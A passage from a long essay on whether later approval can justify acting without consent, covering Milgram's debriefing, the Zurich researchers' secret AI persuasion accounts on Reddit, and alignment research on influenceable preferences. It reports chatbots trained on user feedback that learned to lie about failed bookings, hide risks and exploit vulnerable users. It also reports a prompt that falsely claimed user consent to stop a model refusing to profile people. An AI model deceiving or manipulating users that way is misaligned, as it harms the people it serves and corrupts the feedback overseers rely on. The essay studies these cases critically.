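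Milgram's survey had a 92% response rate, which few surveys of emergency patients come near, so people who didn't reply cannot explain his result. The result is weak because of what he had told the participants before they answered.

Milgram had reported that every participant learned at the end of the session at least that the victim had not received dangerous shocks, and then had a friendly reconciliation with him. The psychologist Gina Perry searched the Yale archive and interviewed former participants for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012). She concluded that most had left the laboratory still believing they had given real shocks, though milder ones than they had feared. Milgram worried that they would talk and spoil the experiment for later volunteers. Many learned the whole truth only from a report he mailed them months later. One man wrote that he had checked the death notices in the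 local newspaper for two weeks, in case he had helped to kill the victim.

Participants received the survey with that report, and the question about being glad began "Now that I have read the report". Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and colleagues studied the participants' written comments for *'Happy to Have Been of Service'* (2015). They think the main thing to explain is how happy people were to have taken part. They attribute this happiness to Milgram having convinced participants that they had contributed to important and progressive science.

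If that is right, the same thing may have produced both the obedience and the approval. In the laboratory, a scientist told 40 volunteers that the experiment required them to go on, and most did. Months later the scientist sent them a report on how valuable the experiment had been, and most were glad to have taken part. People who had obeyed in the laboratory were not independent judges of that report. We can't tell from the archive how much difference the report made, because Milgram did not send a neutral version to a comparison group, and some participants may have had good reasons to be glad. But he deceived these people, chose when to tell them the truth, wrote the explanation and then asked for their opinion. A developer who trains an AI system on people's approval should expect a similar problem.

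By 1977 Milgram was suggesting two ways to get something more like permission in advance. Researchers could describe a planned experiment to other people and go ahead only if most found it acceptable, which he called presumptive consent. Like community consultation, this doesn't identify the individuals who would object. Researchers could also recruit a pool of volunteers who had agreed that some studies might involve deception or stress. The federal exemption now requires roughly this second kind of agreement, but it covers only studies far milder than Milgram's.

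### False beliefs that survive the truth

Even a prompt and honest debriefing may not remove the belief that the researchers planted. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed this in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975). They asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then told them that they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. The experimenter then explained thoroughly that the scores were fictitious and asked the students to estimate how well they had really done. Students who had been told they did well still rated themselves higher than those who had been told they did badly.

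A probable explanation is that people look for reasons why a result is true. A student who hears that she scored poorly at judging suicide notes may remember that she failed to notice when her roommate was unhappy. When the experimenter withdraws the score, she still has the memory, and it seems to her like independent evidence.

In the second experiment, other students observed the whole procedure, including the debriefing. They too kept a false impression of the participants' ability. The researchers also tried a fuller debriefing, explaining to participants how beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. This generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves.

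Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler (2007), in *The Perseverance Effect in the Debriefing Paradigm*, found a simpler remedy. When they told participants only that their test scores were false, the scores still affected how participants saw themselves, but the effect largely disappeared when they added that the test itself measured nothing. Presumably, a student who hears only that her score was false can still suppose that she would have scored badly on the real test. Leonie Miketta and Malte Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but Still Troubled?*, gave people false bad news about their abilities and found that some of the ill effects could outlast even careful debriefing.

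False beliefs about the world may be easier to correct. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had an AI argue for conspiracy theories. The consent form warned participants that what they read might not be accurate, and everyone the AI had tried to mislead had to complete a structured correction before leaving. The corrections reversed the false beliefs the AI had produced. This is encouraging, but unlike someone who deceives strangers on the internet, the researchers knew exactly which beliefs they had planted and could keep each person in the study until the correction was finished.

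### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Reddit is a website of thousands of discussion forums called subreddits, and volunteers moderate most of them. On r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a mark called a delta. The subreddit's rules forbid undisclosed use of AI.

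Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the method. A program picked suitable new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three treatments. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views, which a separate model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. The program then waited at least ten minutes before posting the reply so that it would look human. A researcher read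 every comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful.

The researchers started with 34 accounts. According to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them from other users within two weeks, and the other 13 carried on.

Many comments claimed invented identities or experiences. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and others claimed to be a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) argue that such claims were central to how the accounts tried to persuade. They used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity or personal experience. These claims matter because people on the forum give weight to experience. A rape survivor's view of how courts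 treat male victims is a kind of evidence, but this account's experience was invented.

The draft reports that the personalised comments won deltas 18% of the time, the comments based on the post alone 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. Human commenters won them about 3% of the time. These results cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers discarded posts that were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of under 8%. This rate may be lower because the totals include the discarded posts. A delta doesn't show that anyone still held the new opinion a week later.

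The gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error. Profiling people from their posting history was among the most intrusive things the researchers did, and there is no clear sign that it made the comments more persuasive.

### What the ethics committee had said

In April 2024, the researchers asked a University of Zurich ethics committee to approve four studies, one of which used AI accounts on forums. The committee called that one "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes a university spokesperson as saying that such recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

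The researchers followed neither of the last two recommendations. They also replaced the original plan, in which the AI would argue from people's values, with personalised arguments, without going back to the committee. The Zurich committee could only advise, whereas an American board reviewing a study under 21 CFR 50.24 could have stopped it.

404 Media also published part of the instructions to the model that profiled users. In them, the researchers told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. No user had done so. Commercial models sometimes refuse to profile private individuals, and the researchers presumably included this claim to prevent a refusal. If so, they invented the users' consent to get past one of the few remaining safeguards.

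### The forum refuses

On 17 March 2025 the researchers wrote to the moderators, describing their message as a disclosure step in an approved study. They admitted and apologised for breaking the rule against AI-written comments, but maintained that the topic was important enough to justify it. They asked to debrief the forum. A moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised to get such a negative reaction (*‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’*, 2025).

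The moderators complained to the university, asking for a public apology and for the results to stay unpublished. More than a month later, the moderators told the members themselves. In their announcement of 26 April (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*), they wrote that they would have declined if the researchers had asked beforehand, and they called the forum "a decidedly human space". Members called the experiment "violating" and "infuriating", and one of the researchers told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

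The researchers argued in their defense that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Real manipulators don't announce themselves, so an experiment with consent would not show what they could do. The researchers also pointed out that posters on this forum ask for arguments against their own views.

The second point is weak. The posters had invited arguments from people, on a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI. Their invitation didn't extend to studying their posting history or making up a story of rape.

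Later research gives the first point some support. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 participants different versions of a chatbot. One version quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation (0.36). So hidden persuasion in everyday use can work very differently from persuasion in a typical experiment, as the Zurich researchers suspected. But Kalla's participants used a chatbot built for the experiment, so Kalla did not need to plant fictitious people in somebody else's forum.

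Other research suggests that some of the secrecy was unnecessary. In the experiments for *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by about nine points on average. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran experiments with people who had agreed to take part but did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity. These studies show that researchers can learn a good deal about how persuasive AI is from people who know they are in a study, although they don't reproduce a lively argument among strangers on Reddit.

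A simpler objection to the researchers' defence is that they could have told the moderators. Telling the posters would have ruined the experiment, but moderators can keep a secret. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers, especially those who ask first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). The researchers had no scientific reason to leave the moderators out, unless they expected a refusal. The FDA's principle is not to waive consent where people would refuse if asked, and it would have stopped this study.

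### What happened afterward

In its first reply to the moderators, the university said it had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It had no power to prevent publication, and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal. It promised stricter review in future, including coordination with online communities before experiments begin.

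Positions changed quickly once newspapers reported the story. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers offered a "full and deeply felt apology". According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they also promised never to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. The university then told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its staff or students worked on the project while it ran. That statement is hard to reconcile with the ethics approval the researchers had cited to the moderators, and it left nobody clearly responsible.

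With Reddit's permission, the moderators later released an archive of the AI-written comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed these comments in 2026, so other researchers are now learning from the experiment even though the people who ran it gave up its results.

The moderators refused to ratify the experiment. They could not speak for every member, but they were entitled to decide what the forum allows, and their refusal had some effect because the researchers had not yet published. It could not affect the arguments that had already taken place. The debriefing was also incomplete. The announcement listed 13 accounts, so a member who saw it could check whether one of them had replied to her, but she could not learn from it what a model had inferred about her ethnicity or politics. If she had awarded a delta to the invented rape survivor, nobody followed up to help her work out which of her new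 opinions were based on anything true.

### The Facebook experiment

Critics compared the case with an earlier scandal. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote.

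The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Few people read such policies, and Facebook added the word "research" to its policy only after the experiment. The company did not debrief the users. Most learned of the experiment from the news more than two years later and could not tell whether they had been in it. The journal published an expression of concern that the procedure may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

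By the usual measures, Facebook did worse than the Zurich researchers, because it experimented on hundreds of times as many people and made no attempt at disclosure. Yet Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities, told The Atlantic that the Reddit users were more upset because their case "felt a lot more personal". Facebook had rearranged real posts by people's friends, while Reddit users had given time and sympathy to someone who did not exist. Later disapproval seems to depend at least as much on the kind of deception as on the number of people affected or the size of the measured effect.

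### How much a debriefing can repair

Debriefing works best when researchers plan it from the start. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants agreed to talk to a chatbot that imitated human behaviour, but did not know that it was following hidden conversational strategies. In a later interview, the researchers revealed these strategies one at a time, then explained the rest of the deception, answered questions and let people withdraw their data. Participants then knew what had happened and could control the use of their data. But they still had not chosen to be manipulated in that way. They had agreed to something slightly different, and learning the truth later did not change what they knew when they agreed.

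A participant who learns that researchers deceived her can forgive them or decide that she doesn't mind. Most participants in mild studies probably do one or the other, and it would be silly to treat every harmless trick in a psychology laboratory as a grave wrong. But the deception in these studies is tolerable because it is small and the participants know they are in a study. Debriefing can't make deception tolerable by itself, since Milgram's volunteers were debriefed too and that didn't make it tolerable to deceive them.

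Debriefing also reaches only the participants. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that the Zurich researchers also wronged the groups the accounts impersonated, the forum as a place for debate, and other scientists, who depend on public trust. Disclosure can make some of these harms worse. Before April 2025, members of r/ChangeMyView could assume that a stranger describing a painful experience had probably had it. The announcement gave them good reason to doubt this. The researchers were still right to disclose, because the members' earlier confidence was misplaced, but disclosure could not restore the forum's lost trust.

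Online researchers often find even a basic debriefing inconvenient. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards without their consent between April 2025 and January 2026. Some awards came from an account that claimed to be a bot and others from one that claimed to be a person, though the same automated procedure ran both. The messages praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity at random, whatever the user had written. The researchers had ethics approval, avoided sensitive topics and decided not to collect more data once the awards appeared to do no good. They consider individual debriefing unviable because users are unlikely to remember the award, so they plan a single public post when the study is published.

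Disclosing the deception only in a public post may be proportionate for a compliment worth a dollar. But the reasoning is too convenient, since the researchers had already sent each recipient a personal message and could presumably have sent another. Few recipients will see the post, and the rest will have no chance to object to the use of their data, including the activity history that the researchers downloaded for each of them.

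An AI assistant that secretly steers a user away from gambling could later show him every article and advert it had changed, and he could then switch it off. He would still have spent weeks making choices that the assistant had arranged for him. It would have done better to ask him during setup whether it might sometimes influence him without saying so, for which purposes and for how long. Asking would have made the influence very little less effective, because the question would not have revealed any particular trick, and he could have said no.

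## Can an AI produce the approval it later asks for?

Suppose the assistant never asked, and tells the gambler the truth only after two months. He says he is glad. He can be sincere even if the assistant helped produce that answer.

### The babysitter's problem

Ramana Kumar's babysitter example in *Consent across power differentials* shows why a powerful person can influence any sign of agreement, even without meaning to. A babysitter often knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation she might set up. Suppose she knows that he will want to go to the park if she mentions the swings, and will want a film if she is already on the sofa. She would like him to choose for himself, but she has to say something and sit somewhere, and she can foresee what he will choose in each case.

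Kumar deliberately sets aside bad motives. We have some idea how to guard against advertisers and colonisers, who have their own agendas. But the problem remains even if the babysitter loves the child, because it comes from how well she can predict him. Making an AI kinder would therefore not remove the problem, and greater capability would worsen it.

The old objection to subsequent consent was that someone could brainwash a person into approving. A well-meaning AI could avoid doing that, but some influence is unavoidable. Even a babysitter who says nothing affects what the child asks for. The problem also affects prior consent, because an AI could word a request so that almost anyone would agree. Asking afterward makes it worse, since the intervention itself may already have changed the person who answers.

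Kumar tentatively suggests that people reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, leaving the weaker party room to change their mind. This is sensible advice for a long relationship, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give a particular "yes".

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave a version of the problem a mathematical form. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI acts in steps and a fixed reward function awards points for each step. Carroll and colleagues introduced the dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which the points depend on the state of mind of a person who can change. It has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

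- S is the set of possible states of the outside world. The state at step t is sₜ.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, including any beliefs, moods and preferences that affect their judgement. A single state of mind is θ, and the one at step t is θₜ.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI. The action at step t is aₜ.
- T gives the probability of each next state of the world, sₜ₊₁, and next state of mind, θₜ₊₁, given the present ones and the AI's action.
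- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the number of points that a person in state of mind θ would give to that step.

A policy, π, is the AI's rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps that count. Following a policy for H steps produces a trajectory, ξ, the complete record of what the AI did and how the world and the person changed. The designers choose a formula, U(ξ), that turns this record into one score, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected score. With a single fixed reward function, they can simply add up the points, but here the points depend on the person's state of mind, which can change, so the designers must also decide which state of mind to use.

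In the paper's main example, an AI can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state of mind. Nothing else changes. The natural Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. The influenced Bob gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more conspiracy theories. Each applies his scores to every step of a policy, including the steps at which he would be in the other state of mind.

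Bob starts in his natural state. If the designers go by his initial view, θ₀, the score is the sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) from t = 0 to t = H − 1. If they go by his view at each moment, they replace θ₀ with θₜ, and if they go by his final view, they replace it with θ_H, his state of mind once the last step is over. Over three steps, the scores are:

| Whose judgement counts | AI always leaves Bob alone | AI always shows him conspiracy theories |
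|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial view | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's view at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's final view | 30 | 300 |

Only Bob's initial view favours leaving him alone. If the designers go by his view at each moment, changing him loses 100 points at the first step, which the natural Bob hates, but the influenced Bob awards 100 points at every step after that. Over H steps, changing him scores 100H − 200, compared with 10H for leaving him alone. Leaving him alone is still better over two steps, by 20 points to 0, but changing him is better over any longer horizon. Over ten steps, the AI would score 800 by changing him instead of 100.

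The final view corresponds to asking for approval afterward, and it gives the AI the strongest reason to change Bob. The AI only has to show him a conspiracy theory once, and the converted Bob then awards 100 points for the conversion. The natural Bob's objection is not counted because nobody asks him.

A defender of the moment-by-moment score could reply that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes points from different states of mind are comparable, which philosophers dispute. One could let the natural Bob object more strongly the longer the horizon is, so that changing him never raises the total score. But the influenced Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and the two could go on doing this indefinitely.

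Carroll and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond Bob's particular numbers, for any finite case with two states of mind, predictable effects and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average in the long run than the original person could be, then over a long enough horizon the AI scores best by changing them. Shortening the horizon doesn't always solve the problem. A news service that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because its readers' loss of trust comes later.

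### Why Bob's first opinion is not enough

Designers shouldn't always go by what people want at the start, though the table might suggest that they should. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the AI. Under his initial view, every conspiracy theory earns 100 points, so the AI keeps supplying them. If he later changes his mind and asks it to stop, it will convert him back, because only his initial view counts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because once the AI has influenced him, he will say that he wants to stay as he is.

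Under ordinary prior consent, a patient who agrees to a course of treatment can withdraw halfway through. This score lacks that protection, because an AI that relies only on her initial view treats her first answer as irrevocable.

A person's initial view can even give an AI a reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An AI that goes by his initial view persuades him to become one. He then hates being a poet, but the AI keeps encouraging him to serve an ambition he no longer has.

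The paper compares eight scoring rules and finds a fault in each:

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Fault |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| The person's final view | Any change pays if the person ends up approving strongly enough |
| The person's initial view | It locks in the starting view, and can make someone like Derek miserable |
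| The views the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on those views, and would still push Derek into poetry |
| The view at each moment, using only policies that leave the person's views to develop as they would have without the AI | There may be little or nothing the AI can do |
| The person's view of the next step only | Clickbait can still win, and the AI cannot plan ahead |
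| One view that the designers choose as the right one | They may choose badly, and the AI may still change the person away from it |
| Every view the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last rule is the most cautious. It would protect Bob, because his natural self objects to conspiracy theories. But it would also stop an AI from helping someone if she would object in even one state of mind she might reach.

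These small invented examples prove only that each rule can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory that covers every case. But a friend usually can't predict or steer you nearly as well as the AI steers Bob.

### Would the person endorse it in the end?

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should stop trying to prevent all influence, since any system people use regularly will affect what they want. They propose that an AI promote a person's well-being within several limits, including reflective endorsement, which concerns the person's later judgement.

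Let τ be everything that happens up to time T, including any changes in the person, and let θ_T be her preferences at that time. D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back on τ with those preferences. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The AI may follow a policy only if D_refl stays within a tolerance, ε_refl.

Making later approval a condition is safer than making it the goal, because once a person is satisfied enough, the AI gains nothing by making them ecstatic. But this condition alone would not protect Bob, because after being influenced he looks back and wouldn't change anything, so his dissatisfaction is zero.

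Some of the other limits might protect Bob. One restricts how far and how fast the AI may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. Another forbids the AI to make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate on average, which would rule out false conspiracy theories. Most of Bob's protection would come from this second limit, which doesn't depend on his approval.

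Kanwal and Tran leave much of reflective endorsement undefined. They do not say how to find out or infer how dissatisfied someone is, which parts of the past count as things that could have gone differently, or how to combine a person's passing wants with their deeper values when they conflict. They also leave open the size of the tolerance and the choice of T, either of which could easily decide the outcome. The gambler might be furious on the day he learns the truth, grateful a month later and indifferent after a year. The paper presents these gaps as open research questions, so it mostly lists what a test would need rather than providing one that anyone could run.

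### Training a chatbot on applause

Developers commonly train chatbots partly on human feedback. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard method to using a person's final view, because she judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled her.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. They trained it on the simulated users' ratings of its replies, collected new ratings and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

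In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, and the booking system failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the chatbot reported it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Another setting was more like Bob's case. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. Their approval was real in the sense that the experience had pleased them. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic because it assumes the harmful choice will be pleasant.

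They also tested what happens if only a few users reward bad advice. In conversations resembling therapy, they made some users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged their harmful impulses. The rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage those impulses while advising everyone else properly. A survey of all its users would show very high approval, nearly all of it deserved, without revealing the harm to the vulnerable users.

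The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models.

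When the researchers let a trained chatbot write private notes before replying, it almost always used them to justify the harmful advice as good for the user. Such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but they are a good reason not to rely on an AI's assurance that someone will thank it later.

All of these users were simulated, and the chatbots were small, although larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users.

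### What real users reward

Developers who work with real ratings have met milder versions of this problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes commercial chatbots whose developers built a model to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. Users often gave one at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictions favoured flattery. Users seldom gave one for a clarifying question, only for the answer that followed, so the predictions also favoured long answers over asking what the user wanted. The developers decided not to train directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

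Asking for consent before acting is a kind of clarifying question, so the neglect of clarifying questions matters here. An AI that learns from approval given at the end may learn that asking for permission first does not increase that approval.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about the world, take over her moral judgements or make personal decisions for her. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which could distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

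They then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. This doesn't prove that users liked the disempowering part, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Some people may also want someone else to decide for them.

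A small number of users acted on what Claude had told them. In about 50 cases, users had adopted elaborate false beliefs, for example that the police were watching them, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In about 50 other cases, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written for them, and many regretted it at once, with one writing that "it wasn't me".

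The ratings fit this pattern. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief got a thumbs-up more often than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values got one far less often. A woman who sends her boyfriend the wrong message soon sees his reply, but a man who believes the police are following him isn't corrected by what happens next, because he interprets it through that belief. If asked later whether the assistant had helped, he would give it another thumbs-up.

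*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment comparing flattering and less flattering AI replies about conflicts between people. Those who got the flattering replies rated them 0.38 points higher for quality and said they were more likely to come back, by 0.51 points. They also felt 1.08 points more strongly that they were in the right and were 0.53 points less willing to repair the conflict.

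Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and guides a chatbot's training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. The preference model therefore did not push the chatbot toward disempowering people, as the raw ratings might have, but it didn't make the replies less disempowering either.

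### When hindsight is better

Later judgement still has value. Before an event, people have to guess how it will turn out and how they will feel, and they often guess badly, whereas afterward they know. A woman who has learned the piano is a better judge of her childhood lessons than she was at six, even though the lessons helped form her taste. Designers who always preferred the earlier opinion would hold people to what they wanted before they knew much about it.

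Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the value of hindsight in training a shopping chatbot. They trained one version on ratings given as soon as the conversation ended and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase, when the rater could see more of how the choice had turned out. Language models supplied both sets of ratings. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two versions. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products because the shop hid their features.

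Right after the conversation, buyers rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and the one trained with hindsight about equally, with averages of 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return their purchase, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. In one example, the first chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the second answered correctly.

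The reason is that an immediate rating depends on the shopper's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by lying. Lying can't change how many pixels the television has. Liang and colleagues show that the advantage holds even if the AI predicts the outcome itself, as long as the prediction isn't based on what the chatbot told the shopper.

This is strong evidence for asking people after they have seen the result. But the shopper's requirement stayed the same, and the formal model also keeps the person's preferences fixed, letting the AI influence only her beliefs about what will happen. In Bob's case, the AI changes what he wants, and learning the outcome would not make him regret it. Hindsight helps most when a person can see the outcome and judges it by a standard the AI has not changed. The woman whose boyfriend stopped answering could do this, but the man who thought the police were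 following him could not.

An AI that unlocks a door for a collapsed man is therefore in a fairly good position to learn from his later opinion. He can see that he is alive and that the lock needs mending, and the AI's actions are unlikely to have changed how much he cares about either. The gambler's later opinion is less reliable because, although he can check his bank balance, the assistant has been working to change his attitude to gambling itself.

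### Can anyone tell learning from manipulation?

In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and looking at bad news on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she has more energy and is in favour of them, even for the times when she is tired. The mathematics is exactly the same as in Bob's case, including the points, yet many people who are appalled by what the AI does to Bob would think the trainer was doing Diana a favour.

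So we can't tell learning from manipulation by the scores alone, or by whether the person ends up pleased. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift over time. A person's answers may change because she has worked out what she thinks, which the AI should respect, or because they are partly random, which it may ignore. We have to know what caused the change to tell which it is.

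The usual proposal is to look at how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes persuasion as influence that can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate. Manipulation often works covertly, by hiding what the influencer wants or by exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses. If the assistant shows the gambler how much he has lost since January, he can check the figure and decide he doesn't care. If it shows him stories about ruined families whenever it detects that he is lonely, he has little chance to judge what it is doing.

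*The Hidden Puppet Master* separates whether influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. Hidden aims, exploited weaknesses and targeting at the individual are signs of manipulation, though a case need not have all of them. Whether the influence benefits the user is a separate question. This distinction is useful when an AI means well, because we can still say that the assistant manipulated the gambler even if he is better off. His later gratitude is evidence about whether he benefited, but not about whether the assistant manipulated him.

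The distinction is less clear in practice. Nearly all teaching relies partly on things the pupil doesn't evaluate, such as the teacher's enthusiasm. An honest argument can also exploit a weakness if the speaker knows the listener is exhausted and will agree to anything.

Researchers can measure parts of this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both an AI's effect on people and its behaviour. To measure the effect, the researchers compare people who talked to an AI with people who only read a static card, counting how many strengthened their original belief, switched sides, or acted differently. To measure behaviour, they look for manipulative techniques in what the AI wrote. Both measurements are necessary because a good teacher would also change more minds than a card, and an AI might use manipulative techniques without changing anyone's mind.

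Unlike Milgram's survey, the comparison with a card includes a group who had not heard the persuader's version. Researchers could test the gambling assistant in a similar way by recruiting gamblers who agree to take part and letting the assistant steer half of them. They could then describe to both halves exactly what the assistant does and ask whether they would want it done to them. If the steered half approved much more often, the assistant would probably have produced some of that approval. The researchers would still have to decide whether the steered gamblers had learned something or had merely got used to it, and they could not tell which individuals would have approved anyway.

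## What do the law and AI developers now say about acting without permission?

Courts have long had to decide what makes an approval valid, mostly in disputes over money and property. Two older bodies of law deal with people who act for someone else without asking first.

### Ratifying what an agent did

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. If an agent makes a deal without authority, the principal can often refuse to honour it. He can also ratify it, and the law then treats the deal as though the agent had authority from the start.

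Ratification mainly settles who has to honour the deal and who can sue whom, though it looks like what Van De Veer thought impossible, a decision on Thursday that changes what someone had a right to do on Tuesday. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, includes a duty to act only within one's authority. An agent who exceeded her authority broke that duty, whatever the principal decides later. By ratifying, the principal usually gives up his claims against her, much as a lender can write off a debt that is already due.

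According to DeMott's *Ratification*, an approval has this effect only if the principal knows all the material facts, decides without coercion and approves something specific. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

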